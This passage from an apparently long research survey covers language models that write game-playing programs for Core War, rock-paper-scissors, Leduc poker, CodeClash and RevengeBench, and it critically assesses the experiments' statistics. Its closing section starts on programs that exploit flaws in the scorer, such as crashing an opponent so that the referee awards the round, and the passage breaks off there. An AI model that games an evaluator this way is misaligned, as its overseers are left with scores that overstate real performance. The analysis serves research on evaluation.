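The 96 runs started from different programs, but their champions became more alike in behavior. Kumar and colleagues measured a champion's behavior by its scores against each of the 317 human programs, and the variance of these scores across runs fell over the rounds. They represented its code with a text embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes from the source code, and the variance of these embeddings stayed about the same. They compare this to convergent evolution, in which different species develop similar traits, such as eyes, by different genetic routes.

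They describe the effect as weak. It doesn't appear in every run and shows up only in statistics over many runs. If the trend they fitted continued, full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. Behavior within each run also changed more slowly in later rounds. They expected some of this slowdown because each new champion makes up a smaller share of the growing list of opponents.

Some of the convergence between runs may reflect higher win rates. If a champion has probability p of winning a duel, the variance of the result is p(1 − p), which falls from 0.25 when p is 50 per cent to 0.16 when p is 80 per cent. Scores can therefore vary less even if the programs' tactics have not become more similar. The evidence about code depends on the embeddings, which contain some information about how programs perform. A linear model based on them explained about 44 per cent of the variance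 in generality (R² ≈ 0.44).

### Human programs as the only yardstick

Kumar and colleagues did not measure exploitability. Their generality measure gives equal weight to 317 programs from two online collections, so a champion could score well by beating many similar programs while losing badly to a tactic few of them use. Running the single-opponent search against a finished champion could test for such weaknesses. That search produced winners against most of the human-written programs, and there is no obvious reason it would fail against evolved ones.

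Human players are still improving too. *What is Core War?*, a website for players, lists new tournament winners from November 2026. It also describes the Nano Core War Challenge, a 2025 contest for very small programs, which scored entries against a Nash equilibrium and then calculated a new one. If that was an equilibrium over known programs, a good score would not rule out an unknown program that could beat the entry, but it would be harder to achieve by beating many weak entries.

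In *DEI*, Donaghy and Rastogi (2026) reran the algorithm with newer language models and a different source of opponents. Models working alone reached a peak generality of 65 to 78 per cent on held-out human-written programs. Donaghy and Rastogi then ran four different models in parallel, with the same total number of model calls, and had them exchange champions. Peak generality rose to 70 to 85 per cent. The gains for individual models ranged from 2 to 12 percentage points, but results varied by 5 to 9 points between runs, so the smaller gains could be due to chance. The exchanged champions also served as starting material for new programs, so some of the gain may have come from borrowed code rather than more varied opponents.

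### COvolve: a mixture instead of the latest program

Digital Red Queen evaluates one program at a time, but an earlier program may be better in some situations. Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *COvolve*, therefore keep a mixture, as PSRO does. The opponent in their system is an environment, such as a maze or a city street, which a language model also writes as code. Each round has four steps:

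1. The language model writes several policies for the newest environment, and the system keeps the best one.
2. The system tests every stored policy in every stored environment and records the success rates in a table.
3. From this table, it computes the mixture of policies with the highest success rate in its worst environment.
4. The language model writes several new environments, and the system keeps the one in which the mixture does worst.

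The newest policy often did worse in earlier environments, while the mixture kept its performance. Sygkounas and colleagues give detailed results from one representative run, because each run creates its own environments and they could not meaningfully average results across runs.

They also tested the policies on held-out environments. In an unfamiliar town in a driving simulator, the mixture averaged 0.71, compared with 0.62 for the newest policy and 0.13 for a mixture that used all the policies equally. A mixture's score is an average of its members' scores, so at least one older policy must have scored higher there than the newest. On three held-out mazes, the mixture and the newest policy both scored a perfect 1.00, but these mazes were much easier than the training mazes.

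The mixture protects against the worst of the stored environments but offers no guarantee about environments the language model never wrote, so the main gap in the Core War evidence remains.

### FAMOU: testing against unseen opponents

Li, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Evaluation*, tested evolved programs against held-out opponents in a capture-the-flag game between teams of three simulated boats. Their system, FAMOU, has a language model rewrite Python programs of 500 to 1,700 lines, and differs from two similar systems in three ways:

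- It adds each new champion to the training opponents.
- It doubles the weight of the opponent against which the champion has its lowest win rate. With five equally weighted opponents, that one's weight rises from 0.2 to 0.4 and the others fall to 0.15 each.
- It confirms promising programs over 20 games per opponent. The quick test uses only three games, and its scores had almost no correlation with those from longer tests.

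All three systems started from the same four handwritten programs and ran for 400 steps. Li and colleagues then tested the results against five handwritten opponents used in training and five held-out ones, also handwritten. The table gives average win rates over three runs. (Some of the training figures follow from the published averages over all ten opponents.)

| Language model | System | Training opponents | Held-out opponents | Drop, in points |
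| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | FAMOU | 74.3% | 61.7% | 12.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | ShinkaEvolve | 78.0% | 34.2% | 43.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | OpenEvolve | 68.8% | 31.2% | 37.6 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | FAMOU | 77.6% | 53.0% | 24.6 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | ShinkaEvolve | 52.3% | 33.5% | 18.8 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | OpenEvolve | 45.2% | 26.2% | 19.0 |

With DeepSeek's model, ShinkaEvolve did slightly better than FAMOU against the training opponents but far worse against the held-out ones, a clear case of overfitting. With Google's Gemini, FAMOU's win rate dropped the most of the three between training and held-out opponents, but its held-out win rate was still the highest. The held-out win rate is a more useful measure than the drop, which can be small because a program never learned to beat its training opponents.

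The evidence that adding past champions caused the improvement is weak. Li and colleagues removed one feature at a time, ran each version once, and measured a combined score for win rate and winning margin. Without past champions among the opponents, the score fell from 0.521 to 0.450, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.084). Without the 20-game tests, it fell to 0.385 (p = 0.002). For a program that wins half its games, the measured win rate has a standard error of 29 percentage points over three games and 11 over 20, so a search that relies on three-game scores often selects programs that won by luck. Li and colleagues also gave all three systems the same number of steps, but FAMOU played extra games and so used more computing than the other two.

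A FAMOU program also competed against other teams' programs in the game's 2026 competition. It placed first in the round-robin on physical boats and third in simulation.

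## Rock-paper-scissors and Leduc poker: language models that write best responses as code

In the Core War experiments, the language model never saw the code of the programs it was trying to beat. Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Space Response Oracles*, put the opponents into the prompt and varied what the model could learn about them. Their method, CSRO for short, follows PSRO's loop for 20 rounds and takes each meta-strategy from the equilibrium of the payoff table. Where PSRO trains a neural network, CSRO gets a Python program from a language model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) in up to three steps:

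1. Write a prompt with the rules of the game, the format the program must follow and some information about the opponents.
2. Have the model write a program to beat the meta-strategy, and measure its average payoff against it.
3. In some versions, have the model revise the program.

Step 1 provides either the opponents' source code or a description of how they play, which a language model writes after reading the code. The prompt can cover all the opponents, only those whose probability exceeds a threshold, or the five most probable. One version of the prompt contains nothing about the opponents.

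Hennes and colleagues compared three ways of producing the reply:

- Zero-shot keeps the first program the model writes.
- Linear refinement checks whether the program loses to the meta-strategy on average. If it does, the model sees the result and tries again, up to ten times. The process stops as soon as a program breaks even.
- AlphaEvolve, an evolutionary system from Google DeepMind, keeps several groups of programs and has the model modify the better ones. It scores each program by its payoff against the meta-strategy and goes on searching after a program breaks even.

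### The RoShamBo bots

The first test was rock-paper-scissors over 1,000 throws. A program can use earlier throws to look for patterns in its opponent's play. Choosing at random is still an equilibrium, but it can't exploit such patterns.

The test opponents come from two RoShamBo (rock-paper-scissors) programming competitions that Darse Billings organized in 1999 and 2000, according to the International Computer Games Association's page *Roshambo*. In *RoShamBo Programming Competition*, Billings (1999) told entrants that they could not submit the random player and shouldn't want to, because it was sure to finish mid-table.

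Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023), in *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors*, turned 43 of the competition programs, or bots, into a standard test. One bot always plays rock, and another plays whatever beats its opponent's last move. A third plays at random, and it had the 27th highest average score when the bots all played one another. The two competition winners, Iocaine Powder and Greenberg, run many predictors at once, follow whichever approach has worked best so far in the match, and allow for opponents who are trying to predict them.

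Lanctot and colleagues score an agent in three ways:

- Population return is its average winnings per match over all 43 bots.
- Within-population exploitability is the most that any single bot wins from it per match.
- The aggregate score is the return minus the exploitability.

Suppose an agent wins 200 from each of 42 bots and loses 500 to the last one. Its return is (42 × 200 − 500)/43, or about 184, which looks strong. But subtracting its exploitability of 500 gives an aggregate score of −316, well below the random player's score of about zero. A real bot, RussRocker4, has similar results. It came fourth in the 1999 competition and has the eighth-highest return of the 43, at 172, but it loses 530 to one opponent, so its aggregate score is −357, which ranks 29th.

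The bots are only a limited test of exploitability. Lanctot and colleagues also trained eight reinforcement-learning agents against each bot and recorded the best result. On average, the bot that did best against a given bot won only 75 per cent as much as the best trained agent did.

The true figure can be much higher still. One bot plays a fixed sequence derived from the digits of pi, and no other bot wins more than 81 from it. An opponent with its code would win all 1,000 throws. The same is true of any program that never randomizes, because an opponent with a copy can run it to find its next move.

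### Results with and without disclosure

The table gives results for the final meta-strategies. PSRO here is the ordinary version, with a neural network trained by an algorithm called IMPALA.

| Method | Opponent information | Return | Exploitability | Aggregate score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero-shot | None | 135.3 ± 10.2 | 614.2 ± 60.8 | −478.9 ± 70.2 |
| Zero-shot | Code, all opponents | 166.6 ± 26.1 | 220.9 ± 92.7 | −54.3 ± 118.7 |
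| Zero-shot | Descriptions, all opponents | 130.2 ± 15.4 | 66.7 ± 25.9 | 63.5 ± 11.4 |
| Linear refinement | Descriptions, all opponents | 99.3 ± 29.9 | 31.6 ± 12.4 | 67.7 ± 21.4 |
| Linear refinement | Code, top five | 159.8 ± 7.7 | 37.7 ± 10.6 | 122.1 ± 9.8 |
| AlphaEvolve | Descriptions, all opponents | 50.5 ± 1.9 | 25.2 ± 20.3 | 25.4 ± 21.6 |
| PSRO | Not applicable | −108.9 ± 17.6 | 423.2 ± 28.0 | −532.1 ± 41.5 |

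(The ± figures must be standard errors, because some of the best runs lie too far from the averages for them to be standard deviations. Most averages cover five runs. The appendix gives three for AlphaEvolve, although the main text gives five.)

Telling the model about its opponents made its programs much harder for the bots to exploit but barely changed how much the programs won on average. With no information, zero-shot programs won 135.3 per match, about the same as with descriptions, but lost 614.2 to the most successful bot. With descriptions, that loss fell to 66.7, a difference far too large to be chance.

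It is much less clear whether code or descriptions work better. Hennes and colleagues suggest that a summary is easier to use in a single attempt than a large amount of source code. Descriptions had the higher aggregate score in all three zero-shot comparisons, but the 118-point gap in the table is no larger than its standard error.

AlphaEvolve had the lowest exploitability of all the variants, but also the lowest return of those in the table apart from PSRO. Hennes and colleagues explain that the equilibrium gives weak programs little probability, so exploiting them does little to improve the search's results. The near-equilibrium poker policies were similarly safe but won little from weak players.

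However, the evidence that AlphaEvolve is safer than linear refinement is weak. The appendix figures imply that AlphaEvolve's three runs had exploitabilities of about 3, 7 and 66, which average about 25. Linear refinement with the same descriptions averaged 31.6, and the difference is well within the margin of error.

These averages are all below the scores of the best older methods. Lanctot and colleagues reported an aggregate score of 148.5 for an algorithm that learned by playing itself and 155.2 for Chinchilla, a language model that predicted the opponent's next move throughout the match. Greenberg, a program from 2000, scores 284.5. But a CSRO program needs no model calls once it is written, while Chinchilla needs 1,000 per match.

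Neural networks can do better at this game than PSRO's poor result suggests. Lanctot and colleagues trained a network with IMPALA directly against the bots, and it reached a return of 220. When they trained it against 33 bots and tested it on the other ten, its return fell to between 120 and 130. The network had partly overfitted to its training opponents, but it still did far better than the PSRO policies.

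### One opponent or five

The appendix compares the three ways of selecting opponents for the prompt. The table gives aggregate scores.

| Method and information | All opponents | Above the threshold | Top five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero-shot, code | −54.3 ± 118.7 | 7.4 ± 45.0 | 30.9 ± 51.0 |
| Zero-shot, descriptions | 63.5 ± 11.4 | 46.9 ± 48.9 | 55.8 ± 40.0 |
| Linear refinement, code | 84.5 ± 26.1 | −125.8 ± 101.6 | 122.1 ± 9.8 |
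| Linear refinement, descriptions | 67.7 ± 21.4 | −26.4 ± 54.2 | −44.3 ± 105.7 |

Showing the top five opponents worked better than using the threshold in three of the four rows, but the difference was clearly larger than its standard error only for linear refinement with code. With descriptions, showing all the opponents worked best.

Hennes and colleagues think the threshold causes overfitting. The equilibrium often puts most of its probability on the newest program, so the threshold may leave only that program in the prompt. The model then writes a narrow reply that beats it but is brittle against the others. Showing the top five programs guarantees some variety.

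This is a plausible conjecture. In the earlier rock-paper-scissors example, double oracle also put all its weight on the newest move until it had found all three. But if the meta-strategy consists almost entirely of one program, the score used for refinement in step 2 also depends almost entirely on that program, even if the prompt shows four more opponents.

A direct test would keep the meta-strategy fixed, show the model one, two or five opponents, and play its replies against stored programs not included in the prompt. Showing five nearly identical programs would help separate the effect of variety from the effect of a longer prompt.

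### Leduc poker

The second test was Leduc poker, played in matches of 100 hands. All the CSRO versions received descriptions of every opponent. The three test opponents were a player who always calls, one who folds whenever possible, and a near-equilibrium policy computed with CFR+, a form of counterfactual regret minimization. The table gives average winnings per match over three runs.

| Method | Against equilibrium | Against always-call | Against always-fold | Return |
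| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaEvolve | −4.4 ± 0.6 | 110.3 ± 9.7 | 42.0 ± 3.2 | 49.3 |
| Linear refinement | −9.8 ± 3.0 | 83.8 ± 5.1 | 57.3 ± 8.8 | 43.8 |
| Zero-shot | −19.6 ± 2.1 | 99.7 ± 3.0 | 41.0 ± 6.1 | 40.4 |
| PSRO | −58.4 ± 3.3 | 57.7 ± 3.3 | 40.7 ± 14.1 | 13.3 |
| Equilibrium | 0.0 | 62.1 ± 0.8 | 57.4 ± 0.2 | 39.8 |

Here, more search raised the return and reduced the loss to the worst opponent. AlphaEvolve's programs won far more than the equilibrium policy against always-call, but less against always-fold.

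The most profitable program estimates how often the opponent will fold and its own chance of winning a showdown, then calculates the value of a raise much as local best response does. For each situation, it starts its counts with one imaginary fold, call and raise, then adds the opponent's actions. After 20 calls in the same situation, it estimates the chance of a fold at 1 in 23, so bluffing has little estimated value.

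Every other method did worst against the equilibrium policy, so a program's exploitability here is just its loss to that policy. Hennes and colleagues describe AlphaEvolve's score of 4.4 as effectively matching the equilibrium solver. But losses to an equilibrium policy can greatly understate exploitability, as they did for the Leduc agent that Timbers and colleagues trained. The most profitable CSRO program also never randomizes, so an opponent who had read its code could often narrow down its hand from its bets.

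Leduc is small enough for researchers to measure exploitability exactly. A CSRO program changes its play as it learns, but they could freeze its memory after, say, 50 hands and compute a best response for the next hand. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) reports exact exploitability for a different set of evolved programs, which combine search with other components. No stage of the evolution optimized for exploitability. The best version scored 0.91 in Leduc, compared with 2.37 for random play. Adding an evolved component that samples the hidden information raised the score to 1.21 and also increased exploitability in liar's dice.

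### What the model may have known already

The source code of the RoShamBo bots is public, so Gemini may have seen the test opponents, or programs that beat them, during its training. Hennes and colleagues accept that the training data probably contain strategies for rock-paper-scissors, but reply that the model still has to respond to a particular mixture of new programs, which takes more than recall. Their argument may explain why exploitability falls when the model gets information about its opponents, but it can't explain the return of 135.3 that the model achieved without that information.

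The program with the highest return, 238.3, resembles the competition winners. It runs 32 predictors, including some that look for repeated sequences and some designed for an opponent that predicts the program's moves. It weights each predictor's vote by the fifth power of its recent score, so a predictor with twice the score of another gets 32 times the weight.

This program's return would have placed it between second and third among the bots. But Hennes and colleagues chose it based on its results against those same bots, so it would probably do somewhat worse against new ones. It also randomizes only on the first throw and to break ties, so an opponent with its code could probably predict most of its moves.

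A cleaner test would use bots written after the model was trained, or an unfamiliar game with the same structure, such as one with five moves that each beat two others.

### Programs tested only against their own population

CSRO extends an earlier method called LLM-PSRO. In *Combining Code Generating Large Language Models and Self-Play*, Bachrach, Toledo and colleagues (2025) applied LLM-PSRO to checkers, using a small language model, CodeLlama 7B. The prompt contains the full code of a "mixture bot", which draws a program from the population before each game according to the equilibrium probabilities. The model independently writes several programs in response, each plays 1,000 games against the mixture bot, and the best one joins the population. The model gets no feedback between attempts, and the prompt grows with every program added.

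Bachrach and colleagues started with three programs and added five. The equilibrium over all eight gave the original three a combined probability of about a quarter, though they were three eighths of the population. They take this as evidence that the programs were getting stronger. But the model wrote the new programs to beat the old ones, so the old ones would lose probability even if the new ones could beat nothing else. In rock-paper-scissors, adding paper to a population that contains only rock reduces rock's probability to zero, even though always playing paper is just as exploitable as always playing rock.

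*PolicyEvolve* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives its model records of play as well as code. In its game, each program controls a ball and has to push the opponent's ball out of a ring. The prompt contains the three highest-rated programs so far, with explanations of how they work. The new program then plays against stored opponents, and a second model call reads the match records, lists the program's weaknesses and suggests changes. Once the program wins more than 60 per cent of its games, it joins the permanent population.

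A program could pass this test while losing every game to a third of its opponents. The choice of opponents may also be narrower than Lv and colleagues intended. They select opponents with probability proportional to e^R, where R is an Elo rating that starts at around 1,200. A program rated ten points above another should win about 51 per cent of their games, but it is 22,000 times as likely to be selected. Unless the software rescales the ratings first, it will nearly always select the highest-rated programs.

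Ratings rose steadily over 20 rounds, and the final program won every match against four comparison programs. One moved at random, two came from prompts alone, and the model had refined the fourth only against the random one. These results provide little evidence about how exploitable the final program is, because Lv and colleagues didn't train an opponent to beat it and a single rating can't reveal cycles.

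### Fictitious play with summaries

In *Enhancing Decision-Making with Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Fictitious Play*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have the model respond to an opponent's whole history. The policies are written instructions that another language model follows during play. In each of four rounds, the model condenses each player's past policies into one summary, then writes a best response to the other players' summaries. Each player's final policy is a summary of its own past policies.

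Shen and colleagues tested this on 13 games and negotiations. They measured strength as the average payoff against eight other methods. To measure robustness, they froze each policy, let a language model rewrite the opponent's instructions over ten rounds, and recorded the policy's lowest payoff.

Responding to the summaries gave a strength of 0.533 and a robustness of 0.421, compared with 0.491 and 0.374 for responding only to the latest policies. The best competing method, which prompts the model to reason about the other players, was almost as strong (0.527) but less robust (0.369).

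The repeated prisoner's dilemma was a large exception, where responding to the latest policy scored 0.899 for strength and responding to the summary scored 0.500. In a single round of this game, defecting earns a higher score whatever the other player does, and Shen and colleagues explain that repeated replies quickly settled on constant defection.

A summary of past policies differs from the average in Brown's fictitious play. If a driver kept left in half of past games and right in the other half, the average is an even mixture of two sensible policies, but a summary might describe driving down the middle, which the driver never did. Robinson's proof that the average converges in zero-sum games therefore doesn't apply to summaries, and Shen and colleagues leave convergence as an open question.

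The attackers in the robustness test overfitted too. Against most methods, they were most effective in rounds two to four, and further rewriting often weakened them. Shen and colleagues conclude that ten rounds are enough to estimate exploitability for most methods. The Go experiments suggest more caution, because their attackers sometimes got stuck during training. Each round of rewriting in the robustness test also used only four matches, so an attacker could easily mistake a lucky result for a weakness in its opponent.

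## CodeClash and RevengeBench: does reading the opponent's code help?

When Hennes and colleagues told a language model about its opponents, the rock-paper-scissors programs it wrote became harder to exploit but won about as much as before. Two other experiments test more directly what a model gains from seeing an opponent's code. In CodeClash, both players can read each other's code and keep rewriting their own. In RevengeBench, only one player gets the other's code, and the opponent never changes.

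### CodeClash with the code hidden

Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025), in *CodeClash*, had language models compete by writing game-playing programs. The six games include Core War, poker and Halite, in which programs compete for territory on a grid. A tournament between two models has 15 rounds, and each round has two phases:

1. Each model edits its own code, using up to 30 commands.
2. The two programs play each other many times, usually 1,000, and the program with the higher score wins the round. If only one program runs, it wins by default.

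Normally, neither model can see the other's code. Yang and colleagues chose this rule because human developers usually work independently and can keep their code private. The opponent is still partly disclosed, because both models receive the game logs after each round. (A model otherwise remembers nothing between rounds except what it has saved with its code.)

Most models made little use of the logs. Yang and colleagues had GPT-5 judge whether anything a model had read or tested in a round could justify the changes it made. For every model except the two versions of Claude Sonnet, GPT-5 found no such justification in more than 65 per cent of rounds. It agreed with the majority of three human judges in 91 per cent of a sample of 100. Many models also skipped testing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 checked its changes in 56 per cent of rounds, GPT-5 in 50 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Pro in about 20 per cent.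 More information may not help models much if they neglect what they already have.

### CodeClash with the code visible

To test disclosure, Yang and colleagues gave each model a read-only copy of its opponent's code from the previous round before it started editing. Three models took part. Each pair played ten tournaments, so each model played 300 rounds. (The figures for hidden code in the table follow from the published changes.)

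| Model | Rounds won, code hidden | Rounds won, code visible | Change, in points | Rounds in which it opened the opponent's code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 66.8% | 74.6% | +7.8 | 12.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.0% | 53.2% | −1.8 | 99.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.2% | 22.7% | −5.5 | 52.9% |

The main text of the paper says the game was Core War, but the appendix says it was Halite, and the appendix is almost certainly right. In the ordinary Core War tournaments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an Elo rating of 1,641 and GPT-5 had 1,199, so GPT-5 should have won about 7 per cent of its tournaments against Claude. In Halite, GPT-5 led by 1,522 to 1,408, which fits the order in the table.

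GPT-5 gained the most even though it rarely looked at its opponents' code. If looking helped only in the round when it looked, GPT-5's win rate in those rounds would have had to rise by 61 percentage points to produce an overall gain of 7.8 points. That could happen only if it looked mainly in rounds it was otherwise going to lose. But one look could also help for many rounds, because GPT-5 keeps its program and notes. Or its opponents may have gotten worse. Claude, for example, may have spent its effort countering a version of GPT-5's program that GPT-5 was about to replace.

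Yang and colleagues conclude that frequently inspecting the opponent's code does not necessarily give an advantage. The table supports this, but it can't show whether inspecting the code helps, because the models chose when to do it. GPT-5 and Gemini inspected it less often in the middle of a tournament than at the start or end, so comparing rounds with and without inspection would also compare different stages of the tournament. A better test would put the opponent's code in the prompt in randomly chosen tournaments.

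The changes in win rates could also be due to chance. If rounds were independent, the difference between two sets of 300 rounds would have a standard error of about 4 percentage points, and GPT-5's gain would be about twice that. But each model carries its program over from one round to the next, and in most games a model tends to win either most of the rounds in a tournament or very few. If each tournament counted as a single observation, the standard error would be about 14 points. The true standard error is probably somewhere in between, so even GPT-5's gain is weak evidence of an effect.

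These models also date from 2025, and much more capable ones have appeared since. A newer model might read the opponent's code more often or use it better.

### Reconstructing a policy from its play

In *RevengeBench*, Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues (2026) first studied a different problem, whether a language model can reconstruct a program from its behavior. They collected programs that language models had written for CodeClash, chose 40 for each game and used the 15 with the highest ratings as targets. They excluded Core War because its actions don't suit their similarity measure, leaving 75 targets in five games.

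The model that does the reconstruction, the learner, starts with a simple working program and has five rounds to make it behave like the target:

1. The learner receives records of the target playing 20 opponents, along with a list of situations in which its own program would have acted differently.
2. It edits its program, using up to 30 commands.
3. During the editing, it can also write up to five opponents of its own and see how the target plays against them. Rahmani and colleagues call these opponents probes.

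Probes let the learner test a guess, but only through the game. The learner can't put the target directly into a chosen situation, so it has to write an opponent whose play leads there.

To score a reconstruction, Rahmani and colleagues take situations from the target's games and compare what the two programs would do in each. The action distance D is the average difference, from 0 for identical actions to 1 for completely different ones. In BattleSnake, where each program steers a snake around a grid, D is just the share of turns on which the programs choose different directions. In poker, a slightly different bet counts as a small difference and folding instead of betting as a complete one. The final score is the share of the starting distance that the learner eliminates,

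Δ = 1 − D_min / D₀

where D₀ is the distance of the starting program and D_min is the lowest distance the learner achieves in any round.

Across twelve models using the same basic software, average scores ranged from 34 per cent for GPT-oss-120b to 72 per cent for GPT-5. GPT-5.5 reached 83 per cent with different software and more time to reason. In BattleSnake, GPT-5's best reconstructions still moved in a different direction from the target on about 15 per cent of turns.

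Rahmani and colleagues tested four models as learners in five games, with and without probes. Probes reduced the distance in 16 of the 20 model-game combinations, but the average reduction across all 20 was only 0.013. Stronger models wrote probes to answer a particular question, such as how the target breaks ties between two good moves. Weaker models often submitted a probe opponent that did nothing.

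A reconstruction with a low distance can still be inaccurate in the situations a counter-policy relies on. The measure covers situations that arise when the target plays ordinary opponents, but a good counter-policy may create unusual ones. KataGo's errors with rings of stones, for example, would hardly affect a distance measured over ordinary games. Rahmani and colleagues acknowledge that rare situations, including ones an opponent deliberately creates, may matter disproportionately.

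### Writing a counter-policy with and without the code

Rahmani and colleagues then tested whether the code helps a model beat the target. A second model, the challenger, had five rounds to write a program against a fixed target, with 30 games per round. It worked under one of three conditions:

- Blind challengers received only the rules of the game.
- Others also received a reconstruction of the target's program.
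- The rest received the target's true source code.

All challengers saw the results after each round, so even the blind ones could learn something about the target. The experiment used five challenger models and four games (the earlier five without poker), with five targets per game and three repetitions. The win rate was the challenger's share of the two programs' combined score, so a win rate of 60 per cent doesn't necessarily mean the challenger won 60 per cent of its games.

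For all five challengers, the average win rate was highest with the true source, lower with the reconstruction and lowest with neither. If the three conditions were equally good and their order were random for each challenger, all five would produce this order in only about one in 7,800 experiments. The effect is therefore probably real, but its size is harder to judge because Rahmani and colleagues plot the win rates without printing the numbers.

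(The main text reports 540 runs and about 81,000 games, which is consistent with 150 games per run. The appendix reports 720 runs, and the full design of five challengers, three conditions, 20 targets and three repetitions would need 900.)

The benefit depended on the challenger. GPT-5's results under the three conditions nearly overlapped. It gained a lot from the true source at first, but the advantage shrank towards zero over the five rounds as its blind programs caught up, so the code mostly saved it time. DeepSeek-v3.2 and Grok-4.1-fast kept their advantage because their blind programs barely improved.

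Rahmani and colleagues also report that weaker challengers gain more, citing correlations between the blind win rate and the gain from seeing code. The correlations ranged from −0.41 for GPT-5 to −0.81 for DeepSeek-v3.2 with the true source, and from −0.43 to −0.66 with the reconstruction. But each correlation compares one model's results across 20 targets, so it shows that a model gains more against targets it finds difficult, not that weaker models gain more.

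Part of the correlation is also an artefact of the calculation. The gain is the informed win rate minus the blind one, so an unlucky blind result both lowers the blind win rate and inflates the gain. If the two win rates were unrelated but varied equally, the correlation would be about −0.71 even with no real effect. Rahmani and colleagues could avoid this by measuring the blind win rate in one repetition and the gain in the other two. The comparison between GPT-5 and the other challengers is better evidence that weaker models gain more, but it involves only five models.

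### Knowing the opponent or copying it

The code may help as an example of good play rather than as information about the opponent, because all the targets were among the best programs in their games. In a symmetric game, a challenger that copied the target would score about 50 per cent on average, so copying would help only challengers that score less than that on their own. Copying an imperfect reconstruction would also work less well than copying the true source. Copying could therefore explain both the order of the three conditions and the larger gains for weaker models.

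To separate the two explanations, another group of challengers could receive the source code of a different program about as strong as the target. If they gained as much as challengers given the target's own code, the benefit would come from having a good example. Any extra gain with the target's code would measure the value of knowing the opponent.

The instructions also differed between conditions. Only challengers with code were told that a well-designed program would do better than "a fragile exploit" and that they should write robust, well-tested code first. This advice might have improved the blind challengers' programs too. But it probably discouraged the most effective uses of the code, such as running a copy of a deterministic target to predict its next move.

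The test also used only the five targets in each game that the learners had reconstructed most accurately, so the reconstructions might have helped much less against the others.

### An opponent that adapts and one that doesn't

The two experiments could give different results even if models used the code equally well in both. Suppose two rock-paper-scissors players both start with rock, and each then plays the move that beats the other's previous one. Both switch to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock, so every round is a tie and neither gains from seeing the other's previous move. Either player would win every round after the first against an opponent who never changed moves, and the targets in RevengeBench are similarly fixed.

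CodeClash also measures each model relative to the others. Each round normally has one winner, so the three models' win rates must add up to about 150 per cent, as they did both with and without visible code. If seeing the code helped all three models equally, their win rates would stay the same. A fairer comparison would show the code to only one player at a time and compare the results with tournaments in which both players or neither can see it.

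RevengeBench provides the program that the challenger is about to face, while CodeClash provides the opponent's previous version, which is less useful the more the opponent has changed since. Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually changed more than 400 lines per round, but many of these were in notes and analysis scripts. Changes to the game-playing code became smaller in later rounds, so by then the previous version was probably a reasonable guide.

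RevengeBench also put the opponent's code in the prompt, whereas CodeClash left models to open it themselves. GPT-5, the only model in both tests, ignored it in 87 per cent of CodeClash rounds.

An opponent that doesn't adapt can still be hard to beat. Yang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play ten tournaments of RobotRumble, a game between teams of robots, against a fixed program written by a human expert. Claude lost all 37,500 games and all 150 rounds. An opponent this strong gives a model very little feedback, because every version of the model's program scores zero. Timbers and colleagues gave the same explanation for their exploiter's failure against stronger chess agents.

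Models got much further when the opponents became stronger gradually. In another test, a model faced 58 human-written RobotRumble programs, starting with the weakest, and had seven rounds to beat each one. It moved up if it won at least three of those rounds, including the last, and it kept its code from one opponent to the next. The best run in one comparison of three models beat the 57th program. However, the test didn't measure whether a model's latest program could still beat the earlier opponents, so a model could climb by overfitting to each opponent in turn.

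### Do these counter-policies lose to other opponents?

Neither experiment with visible code shows whether the resulting programs overfitted. Yang and colleagues tested each program only against the opponent in its tournament, and Rahmani and colleagues tested each challenger only against its target. Rahmani and colleagues warn about fragile exploits, which suggests that they expected overfitting, but they didn't measure it.

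Earlier results are mixed. Johanson and colleagues' poker counter-strategies lost most of their matches against other opponents. Hennes and colleagues' programs became harder to exploit, but the model that wrote them usually had several opponents to consider. RevengeBench challengers face one opponent, as in the poker study, but their instructions call for robust programs.

The data needed for a direct test largely exist, because each game in RevengeBench has 39 programs besides the target. The test could work like this:

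1. Freeze the final program from every run, under all three conditions.
2. Play each one against its target again, and against the other 39 programs for the same game.
3. Compare the blind and informed programs on three results: the win rate against the target, the average against the other 39, and the worst result against any of them.

If the informed programs did better than the blind ones against the target but worse against the other 39, reading the code would have caused overfitting. If they did better against the other 39 too, the challengers would have learned something more general from the code, perhaps just by having a good program to copy.

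The blind programs may overfit too, since they also practise against only one opponent. Testing each challenger's first-round program as well would show whether its results against the other 39 got worse as it adapted to the target. Testing against slightly altered versions of the target would show whether a program relies on one exact threshold or tie-breaking rule, a narrower kind of overfitting. Repeating the experiment without the warning about fragile exploits would show how much the warning contributed to any robustness.

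Playing each of the 540 final programs against the other 39 programs, with 30 games per pairing, would take about 630,000 games, roughly eight times as many as the original experiment. These games would require no more language model calls, but the versions with different instructions would.

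## Policies that exploit the scorer instead of the opponent

The opponents in RevengeBench stayed fixed while a model optimized against them, and so did the software that ran and scored the games. An optimizer in this position submits a program and gets back a number. The number depends on both the opponent and the evaluator, meaning the simulator, rules and scoring code, and it doesn't show which of them produced a gain. If π₂ is the fixed opponent, the measured score of a policy π₁ is

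s(π₁) = u₁(π₁, π₂) + e(π₁, π₂)

where u₁ is the payoff under the intended rules and e is whatever the evaluator adds or subtracts by mistake. A point of e raises the score as much as a point of u₁, so a flaw in the scoring code is as useful as a flaw in the opponent.

Against the earlier rock-paper-scissors opponent, who plays rock half the time, the best legitimate reply is to always play paper, which earns 0.3 per round. But if the referee awards the round to a player whose opponent's program fails to return a move (CodeClash has a similar rule), a program that makes its opponent crash would earn 1 per round. The minimax theorem covers moves in the game, not faults in the software, so the program would earn just as much against an opponent that plays the uniform mixture, whose exploitability is 0.

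Exploits of this kind have targeted the opponent's software, the rule that turns match results into a ranking, and the simulator's record of the game.

### Crashing the opponents

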